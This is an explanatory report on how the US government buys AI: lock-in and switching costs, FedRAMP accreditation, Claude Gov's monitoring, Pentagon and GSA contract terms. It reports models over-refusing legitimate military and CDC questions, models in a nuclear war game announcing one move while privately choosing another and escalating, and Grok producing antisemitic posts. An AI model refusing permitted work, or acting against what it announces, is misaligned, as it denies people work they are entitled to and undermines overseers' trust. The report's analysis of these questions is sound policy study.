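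By the same condition, the agency will tolerate a constraint costing up to q + S/T a month, where q comes from having a better product and S/T from lock-in. With these numbers, the limit is 3 a month if the agency looks six months ahead, but only 1.25 if it looks four years ahead. Lock-in can therefore protect a constraint during a short dispute, but over several years the developer has to rely mostly on the quality of its model.

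The right value for T is unclear. Government will presumably need AI indefinitely, but a comparison between two particular products won't hold for that long. The rival's next release could remove its disadvantage. An agency that expects this might wait before switching, or start the approvals now so it can switch when the rival catches up.

A price rise counts against the same limit. If the agency looks 24 months ahead, it will tolerate a total burden of 1.5 a month. If a constraint accounts for 1 of that, the developer can raise the price by up to 0.5. A developer that charges more at renewal therefore has less leverage left to defend its usage policy.

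The old vendor can also change S. Suppose that 5 of the 12 is work left undone while the replacement waits for approval and testing. If the old vendor keeps its model running until the handover, S falls to 7. The agency then gains by leaving if it needs a model for more than seven months after the handover, instead of 12. A vendor that helps with an orderly phase-out makes itself easier to replace. It may help anyway, because its contract requires it to or because other customers would notice if it cut off service in the middle of someone's work. If the government instead orders staff to stop using a model overnight, it bears the full S. The Pentagon faced this choice over Claude in 2026.

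The developer may need the contract too. Suppose it values the contract at v a month, and values avoiding the lost trust, resignations or harm that would follow from dropping the constraint at k a month. If the agency can credibly threaten to leave, the developer will drop the constraint if v is greater than k, and lose the contract if k is greater. Either way, the constraint stops applying to the agency's work. It survives there only if the agency would lose more by leaving than by staying, and the developer realises this. A developer that badly needs the revenue may give in to a bluff, since it can't see the agency's figures.

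A government can also make refusal more expensive in ways an ordinary customer cannot. A supply-chain risk designation bars a company from covered contracts, so the company may lose much more than the contract in dispute. In the model, this raises v without changing the agency's own switching cost.

The model's weakest assumption is that the agency acts as one person who adds up costs. The political leader who objects to a constraint may never see the bill for replacing the product, while the analysts who would have to rebuild their work may have no part in the decision. The people who decide can also face switching costs that others created, as FedRAMP's own reviewers did with a Microsoft product called GCC High.

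### Microsoft GCC High

GCC High is a version of Office 365, Microsoft's email and document software, for agencies and contractors with sensitive unclassified data. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024), a Microsoft blog post that the company later updated, reports that GCC High received FedRAMP High authorization on December 26, 2024. By then the Justice Department had used it for more than four years.

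The department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, decided to deploy GCC High in early 2020, after outside assessors and the department itself had examined it. That decision put the product on FedRAMP's Marketplace, a listing that the news organisation ProPublica regarded as free advertising and an implied seal of approval. The Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026) retells much of this history from ProPublica's investigation.

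For years, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft to explain how it protected data moving between servers, and they never got a full answer, according to the ProPublica investigation *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026). Some reviewers also worried that the secure network was too exposed to less secure ones. Microsoft told ProPublica that the reviewers' requests were vague and that it could not work out what would satisfy them.

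In 2023 the reviewers learned that Chinese state hackers had broken into Microsoft's government cloud and taken email from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. FedRAMP then told Microsoft that it was ending the review and that the company would have to start again if it wanted full authorization. The Washington Examiner uses "GCC" for both Microsoft's standard government cloud and GCC High, a separate product, so it is unclear from its account whether the hackers got into GCC High.

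Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department, for help. An official there told ProPublica anonymously that John Bergin, who handled government cloud services for Microsoft, pushed the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the product because the Justice Department already had. Rogers, who was still at the department, took Microsoft's side and criticised the reviewers' work, according to several former federal employees. Eric Mill, a former cloud official at GSA, said the department had been too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims. Rogers later joined Microsoft, which says the job had "absolutely no connection" with the authorization.

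Meanwhile, use of the product could spread among defense contractors without FedRAMP's approval. A Pentagon contract rule lets them keep controlled unclassified information in a cloud service that is equivalent to FedRAMP moderate, even if FedRAMP has not authorized it. *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* (Wakeman, April 2024) promoted the product to these contractors on Microsoft's behalf, noting that it had completed several audits at FedRAMP's high level.

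FedRAMP began a new review in 2024. Its team again complained of missing documentation and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway. In the summary document, it gave a reason unrelated to the product's security: "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

Microsoft replied publicly on the day of the investigation. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, calls the investigation "flawed reporting" but does not identify a specific error. Lorimer describes a "comprehensive and exhaustive" review by the Justice Department, accredited assessors and FedRAMP, in which Microsoft supplied extensive technical material. Lorimer also confirms that some items were unresolved when FedRAMP gave its approval, but says that this is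 standard practice and that Microsoft must fix them under a plan that officials continue to monitor.

Dudley and Burke report that GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, told ProPublica only that it refers a provider to investigators if there is credible evidence of materially false claims. This does not explain why FedRAMP authorized a product that its own team could not vouch for. A few months before the authorization, the White House memo *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (M-24-15) had called for "an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies. Mill, who helped write the memo, said that the public does not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

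In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from another ProPublica investigation that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service its government systems, including GCC High. The department bars non-citizens from such work. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, though it said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

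Existing use clearly influenced the outcome, because FedRAMP said so in writing, but this doesn't show that lock-in decided it. There is no way to tell whether the reviewers would have refused a product with the same paperwork and no users. They may have thought the remaining risks were tolerable, or that they could get more from Microsoft under a monitored plan than by turning it away. Much of the account also depends on former officials, some of them anonymous, who were on one side of the argument.

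Even so, the GCC High case suggests that accreditation will do little to discipline an AI developer whose product is already installed. Reviewers doubted the product's security, which FedRAMP exists to assess, and FedRAMP still accredited it. A complaint about what a model refuses or favours would have even less effect, since the review doesn't cover that. However, GCC High is harder to remove than most chatbots because it holds an agency's email and documents.

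### What auditors found about restrictive licences

In a November 2024 audit, GAO asked six agencies about software licences that got in the way of cloud computing, and officials at five said such licences had affected them.

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported from the audit that four vendors made three agencies buy new licences to run software in the cloud, even though the agencies had already licensed it for their own machines. Two vendors charged extra when agencies ran the vendors' software on another company's cloud. Another agency had to pay a conversion fee.

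Other practices tied agencies to a supplier more directly. The Justice Department, NASA and the Social Security Administration each described a vendor that required or encouraged them to run the vendor's software on the vendor's own cloud. One agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when the contract ended, according to GAO, and another had bought hardware that would not work with a different vendor's software.

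These officials' accounts show that licence terms can raise switching costs even when a rival already has every approval it needs. They come from a handful of agencies and concern ordinary software, so they do not show how common the problem is with AI. The own-cloud practice seems the most relevant to AI, because Microsoft and Google sell both AI models and the clouds that run them.

None of the six agencies had complete guidance on identifying and managing these licences. GAO made two recommendations to each, and all but the Justice Department agreed with theirs. An earlier GAO audit had found similar gaps at the Defense Department, whose plans did not cover how to reduce the effects of restrictive licences. An agency that has never estimated the cost of leaving a licence can't calculate whether the bargaining condition holds, and will probably learn the value of S only when it tries to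 leave.

### Free and nearly free offers

In 2021, Microsoft showed how a free product can create a switching cost. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, President Biden asked technology companies to help protect the government. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company also offered agencies a free security upgrade.

In what it internally called the White House Offer, Microsoft would send consultants to install its security products across the government, and agencies would pay nothing for a limited time. ProPublica found that Microsoft designed the offer to bring in billions of dollars in new revenue and to shut competitors out of government contracts. A later ProPublica article reported that Microsoft knew switching to a competitor would be too costly for agencies once they had installed the upgrades and the free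 period had ended.

This is the introductory offer described in the economics literature. In the invented example above, the agency paid a low price in the first year and a high one in the second, and came out even. An agency can manage that if it gets several bids and considers both years together, but one that accepts a gift during an emergency has probably done neither. Federal purchasing rules have long used the term "buying-in" for a version of this problem, in which a company bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the money through later changes or follow-on contracts.

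In 2025 the government sought cheap AI on a much larger scale. GSA launched its OneGov strategy that April so that agencies could buy common technology as if they were a single customer. It had signed 19 agreements by the end of the year, with discounts of up to 90 percent, according to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update*.

Some of the AI products cost agencies almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1, according to Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement*. Google charged 47 cents for Gemini and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok, according to crypto.news' *Three times the US government already failed at tech*. That article lists the Gemini price as per user, though these deals generally set one price for a whole agency. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025), Microsoft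 gave its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to millions of staff whose agencies already paid for G5, one of its government software packages.

The discounts may also have helped these companies through accreditation. FedRAMP announced its priority scheme for chatbots within weeks of the first AI deals, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted the close timing. The scheme requires demand from five large agencies, which is much easier to show when each agency pays a dollar.

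*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these deals with Microsoft's free upgrades. The comparison is reasonable, but the cases differ in two important ways. Security software runs throughout an agency's network, and removing it may leave the agency exposed until a replacement is in place, while an agency can drop a chatbot that staff use in a browser far more easily. Several AI developers also made nearly free offers at once, so an agency could try two or three without committing to one, whereas Microsoft's earlier offer pushed agencies towards a single supplier.

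Still, most of the costs in the table above can build up in a year of use. Staff learn what one model is good at, save their prompts and store their work in it. Because the product costs only a dollar, nobody has to approve a budget for this. By the time the vendor proposes a real price, the agency may have a large S that it never decided to take on.

The first AI deals came up for renewal in the summer of 2026. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that millions of federal employees had used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under agreements due to expire the following month, and warned that "behavioral dependency" might keep agencies from leaving. This prediction is hard to check because little is publicly known about what agencies paid afterwards or how many changed supplier. A price increase alone would not prove lock-in, since any vendor has to charge more than a dollar eventually.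 Better evidence would be agencies that kept paying one vendor while an equally good and fully approved rival charged clearly less.

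## Which values does an accredited model carry into an agency?

An agency that keeps a model for years, because it likes the model or because leaving would cost too much, also keeps that model's behaviour. The developer shapes this behaviour mainly through training, but it can also add software that checks incoming requests and a usage policy that the customer agrees to. The agency or its integrator then adds its own standing instructions. On an isolated classified network, the model's training remains intact, but the developer can see almost nothing else.

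### Four layers

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A model trained to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes will tend to refuse them on any server, connected to the internet or not. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it, but customers of a closed model such as Claude generally have to ask the developer for a different version.

Real-time safeguards are programs, separate from the model, that scan prompts or answers and can block those they classify as harmful. The developer or host can therefore change or remove them without retraining the model. The usage policy is a contract and has no technical effect.

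The agency or integrator writes instructions that the software places before each conversation. A benefits office might tell the model to answer only questions about claims and to quote the relevant rule. Such instructions can change the model's tone, its subject matter and some of its refusals, but only within the limits set by its training.

| Layer | Who controls it after deployment | On an isolated classified network |
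|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, but only by supplying a new model | Survives in full |
| Real-time safeguards | The developer or the host, on a commercial service | Work only if someone installs them there, and the developer may not see the results |
| Usage policy | Both parties, through the contract | Still binds the customer, but the developer can't see a breach |
| Agency's or integrator's instructions | The agency or integrator | Survive, out of the developer's sight |

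### Claude Gov

Claude Gov, Anthropic's national security version, shows what happens to each layer. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, its safeguards differ from those of the civilian models, and it can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The same court's August 2026 decision gives the fullest account, setting out what Anthropic could and could not do once the Pentagon had the model.

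The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block a request or change the model's answer, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the version accepted by the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically or directly see how the department used the model.

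Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans who had broken no law. The model might decline because of its training, but the court made no finding on whether it would. If it complied, the monitor would record a high score and the work would go ahead. The department would probably breach the usage policy, and Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it.

The nearest thing to enforcement in the court record is a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The executive was talking to a software vendor that supported the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop that use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company did not object to it.

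These technical facts come from declarations by Anthropic executives who wanted to show that the company could not sabotage a military system, which is a reason for some caution. But the government had a strong incentive to rebut them and did not. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, a second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

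The contract's limits also covered tasks that Anthropic did not trust its training to handle. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A model's willingness to do a task is therefore poor evidence that its developer approves, since the developer may have forbidden the task by contract precisely because the model would attempt it.

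### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had the opposite problem when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts. They were likely about dangerous pathogens, which public health agencies often ask about and AI developers train their models to treat with caution. It is unclear whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a safeguard around it.

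Anthropic said it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable in a way "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". In an email to the Pentagon, the company described the problem as almost resolved. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had imposed the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the remedy. The Pentagon still later cited the incident as one of its reasons for losing trust in the company.

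Anthropic had written these limits for the general public, and they applied at the CDC because it used the public version of the model. For a time, military users, including an agency that plans offensive cyber operations, had a less restricted model than the CDC did. The CDC needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. Anthropic cooperated, but an agency with a less helpful supplier might have had to accept the refusals or look for a replacement.

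### Advice on war and diplomacy

If every developer's model gave agencies much the same answers, it would hardly matter which models were accredited. Several groups have tested whether the answers differ on questions that governments face.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared seven models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. Their experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must decide whether to accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area. The team swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

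Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to avoid escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were the most likely to recommend force. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when it had only two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when it had a third. The differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation.

Two models from the same developer also differed. Llama 3.1 8B recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. An agency that chose Meta for its models' general outlook could therefore get quite different advice depending on which size it used.

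The models' advice also varied by country. When given two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that all five countries shared. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' 2026 conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, so changing vendor would not have removed that tendency.

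These scenarios have no agreed right answer, and the team does not claim one. It tested the models only in English and ran the closed ones in December 2024. Newer versions have since superseded all seven original models, and CSIS says in *Hawkish AI?* that it evaluates new releases to keep its results current. Old results can still matter in government, though, because accreditation lags behind release. AWS got approval to offer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its government cloud five months after those December tests.

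A more elaborate experiment gave a very different picture of Claude. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and then privately chose one, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons (share of games) | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
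|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini reached all-out war once, deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game made its moves more extreme than it had chosen. No model made even a small concession to its opponent.

Each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 on tactical weapons is three games. Deadlines had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. As Payne acknowledges, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so part of the effect may come from the scenarios themselves.

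Claude was among the most restrained models in the CSIS test and the most ready to use tactical nuclear weapons in this one. The two tests used different versions of Claude and different tasks. The CSIS test asked for advice on a single decision, while this one put the model in charge of a country that could lose. An agency therefore can't assume that a model will follow its developer's position on war. It would have to test the model on tasks close to the intended job, with the instructions it plans to use. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

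The vendors' models also share weaknesses. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral on three real conflicts and repeated the test a year later. The models had improved, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points, according to IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

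### Refusing military questions

Vendors differ much more in what their models will refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 publicly available models on 221 questions. US Army veterans tried to write questions that soldiers would realistically ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. Another model sorted the replies into answers, refusals, deflections (vague replies or changes of subject) and blanks.

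| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 60.3% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 0% | 87.3% | 0% |
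| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, yet they answered about ten times as many of these questions as GPT-5.2 did. A developer can have a strict usage policy without having a model that is reluctant to answer, and vice versa. These were the public versions of the models, however, and a government version may behave differently, as Claude Gov shows.

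The blank replies probably came from the second layer. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that safeguards outside the model caused them, and that a supplier could remove those safeguards fairly easily for a military customer. If so, about a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures to answer had little to do with its trained values. A setting could matter just as much, since Grok answered far more questions with its reasoning mode off than on.

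The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. They also deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so a 95 percent refusal rate on this set does not mean GPT-5.2 would refuse 95 percent of an ordinary officer's requests.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models seldom refused military questions and more often got them wrong. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question asks when an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians is lawful. Average accuracy ranged from 95.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o down to 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B.

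OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini got 94.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions right but answered only 3.5 percent of the veterans' questions, probably because the two sets of questions were so different. Johns and colleagues had checked their multiple-choice questions to avoid violent content, so that a stray keyword would not trigger a refusal, and a model only had to pick A, B or C. The veterans' questions were open-ended and chosen to provoke. A model can evidently answer questions about the law of war accurately and still refuse to help a soldier with a practical problem.

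The few refusals in ARMOR 2025 differed by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Alibaba's Qwen 3 refused some about the law of neutrality, which Johns and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity about sovereignty and borders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since superseded their models from both tests, so the exact rates are out of date, but the contrast between the two kinds of question may well persist.

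### Political slant

On domestic politics, the question is usually whether a model leans left or right. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They found the answers less slanted when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

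This study measures how slanted answers look to readers, who may call an accurate answer slanted, and the leading developers have since replaced the models it tested. Still, one line of standing instructions made a visible difference, which suggests that an agency can adjust slant more easily than, for example, a trained refusal. Accreditation ignores slant, so the federal "unbiased AI" rules address it through purchasing.

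### Grok

Events in July 2025 suggest that an AI model's values do not keep it out of government. On July 8, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Pentagon had presumably chosen the companies before the posts appeared. The announcement therefore shows that the incident did not stop the award, but it does not show that officials looked at the posts and decided they didn't matter. xAI still needed security approvals before staff could use Grok on military data, because this kind of agreement is not an accreditation. None of the usual security criteria would have caught the problem.

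xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, including new instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. It said the change had been live for about 16 hours. If that is right, the fault was in the instructions, and a government version with other instructions might never have produced such posts. It is not very reassuring, though, because the underlying model was evidently capable of them after a fairly small change in wording.

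The civilian side of government seems to have hesitated. WIRED reported in August 2025 that GSA had been about to announce a deal with xAI but dropped it after the posts. GSA signed one by the end of September, so the posts may have delayed Grok's entry by some weeks, through embarrassment rather than formal review.

### When the model changes

To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one, because developers can't patch a model's values as they patch ordinary software. A model in use doesn't drift by itself, although Michael's memo justifying the supply-chain risk designation suggested that Claude might. An accredited product's values therefore change when someone swaps the model, and whether anyone reviews the swap depends on where the product runs.

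If a developer's own service is certified, the certification applies to the service and remains valid when the developer changes the model, as it did when OpenAI added GPT-5.6. FedRAMP's rules on changes do not appear to cover shifts in which requests a model refuses, and AWS's model-by-model authorization is also a security review.

The Pentagon checks more than a FedRAMP assessment does before it approves a new Claude model for operational use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and outside cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic may respond to the department's feedback, but it neither runs nor supervises the tests. A model that had started refusing routine intelligence work would probably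 fail these tests, even though it would pass a FedRAMP assessment.

Tests like these are good at finding changes in how a model handles common requests but are less likely to catch a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances, which is what the government said it feared from Anthropic. The California court noted that the government had offered no evidence that existing tests would miss one. Judges on the federal appeals court in Washington were less confident in testing. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain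 risk*.

On a classified network, the developer decides a new model's values, but the department decides whether and when to install it. If the department doesn't like the new model, it can keep the old one for as long as the contract and the host allow. It then also keeps the old model's faults, including any that the developer has since fixed for everyone else.

A civilian agency that uses a developer's own service has less control, because the developer can replace the model behind it. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments test and audit models routinely, including before deployment. An agency could do this on a small scale by saving a few hundred real prompts and running them on each new model before its staff rely on it. It would also need such a set if it wanted to change vendor.

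## How did terms of use become a condition of government purchase?

A model can hold every security approval an agency needs and still not qualify for purchase. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has used purchasing rules and contracts to set conditions on what a model may say and what its developer may forbid. The conditions for civilian agencies mostly concern political slant, while the Pentagon decided that developers should not restrict lawful military use at all.

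### Political neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. He argued in the order that ideological biases built into a model can make its answers less accurate. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy.

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from slanting its answers towards a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

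If a Labor Department economist asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a truth-seeking model would report that the findings are mixed. A developer that trained the model to always favour one side would breach the neutrality principle. But if the economist asks for a speech supporting an increase, the model may write one, because the user requested the one-sided view.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the details in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated December 11, 2025. The memo covers any language model that an agency buys, including purchases by the military departments. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. New solicitations and orders must include the terms. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where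 practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

An agency must ask each vendor for four things:

- the usage policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

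An agency may ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, as a chatbot that serves the public might. This includes the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

OMB also tells agencies to label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach the agency has identified, so one slanted answer is not enough to lose a contract.

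This paperwork gives buyers some of the information about model behaviour that a FedRAMP package lacks, but most of it comes from the developer. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. A one-year deal signed in August 2025, with no option to extend, could have expired without ever including the new terms. The government gets many of its models through resellers or integrators, and OMB concedes that what an agency can learn in those cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

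M-26-04 does not require a developer to drop any safety constraint. An agency must ask for the usage policy but doesn't have to reject a strict one. If the solicitation allows it, the agency may use the disclosures to compare competing offers, so a strict policy could count against a developer. The neutrality principle might also apply to some refusals. For example, a model's refusal to draft profiles of immigrants reflects a moral judgment its developer trained into it, and an official who disliked that judgment could call it ideological. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, warned soon after the order that it would end up promoting censorship, because agencies would withhold contracts according to their own definitions of truth and neutrality.

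### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order

On January 9, 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

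Defense One (2026) took this to mean that military AI would have to meet only the department's general legal standard for the use of force, not a higher one specific to AI. The order applies equally to routine and sensitive work, so it covers a tool that checks travel claims as well as one that helps choose targets.

The memo bound officials, but a vendor is bound only when it signs a contract containing the term. It is unclear how many contracts had the language by July. The department pressed for the term without waiting for standard wording. Its dispute with Anthropic reportedly grew out of an ultimatum to allow "all lawful purposes", according to *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note to contractors from the law firm Burr & Forman.

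An "any lawful use" term overrides the developer's usage policy but does not change the model's training. A model trained to decline a lawful request will still decline it after the contract is signed. Hegseth dealt with model behaviour separately, banning models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. The department's chief digital and AI office had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion in purchasing. Those benchmarks would determine whether a refusal counts against a model.

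In the same memo, Hegseth tried to speed up the security reviews. The memo lists authorizations to operate among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, whereas earlier ones had taken months to reach secret systems. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

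### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration proposed its own AI clause on March 6, 2026, shortly after the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The clause was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have brought the Pentagon's idea into civilian purchasing. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a task on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

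GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter the weights. So if a separate filter had blocked a CDC scientist's question about a pathogen, the vendor would have had to switch off or adjust the filter. But if the model itself had declined because of its training, the vendor could apparently have left it unchanged. A developer that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to move it from the contract into the model's training, where the agency would find it harder to see or negotiate. The developer could still have asked for a limit in the licence for a particular order, but it would have needed the agency's consent.

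Contractors objected to much of this. GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) called the draft's ban on foreign components "overly broad", because even American companies use open-source parts and staff from other countries.

GSA published a second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. The new draft dropped the broad licence. It would let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only with its commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade group PSC (2026) welcomed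 the narrower licence but still wanted GSA to cut back the government's claims to data and intellectual property.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the more than 75 comments on the second draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no independent authority to issue it government-wide and that a platform company cannot answer for models it does not control. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected instead that the duties would fall on publishers who never see government data.

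The final version of the clause came out at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA apply it before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19 and included changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, and officials can also choose to add it to existing contracts.

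| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
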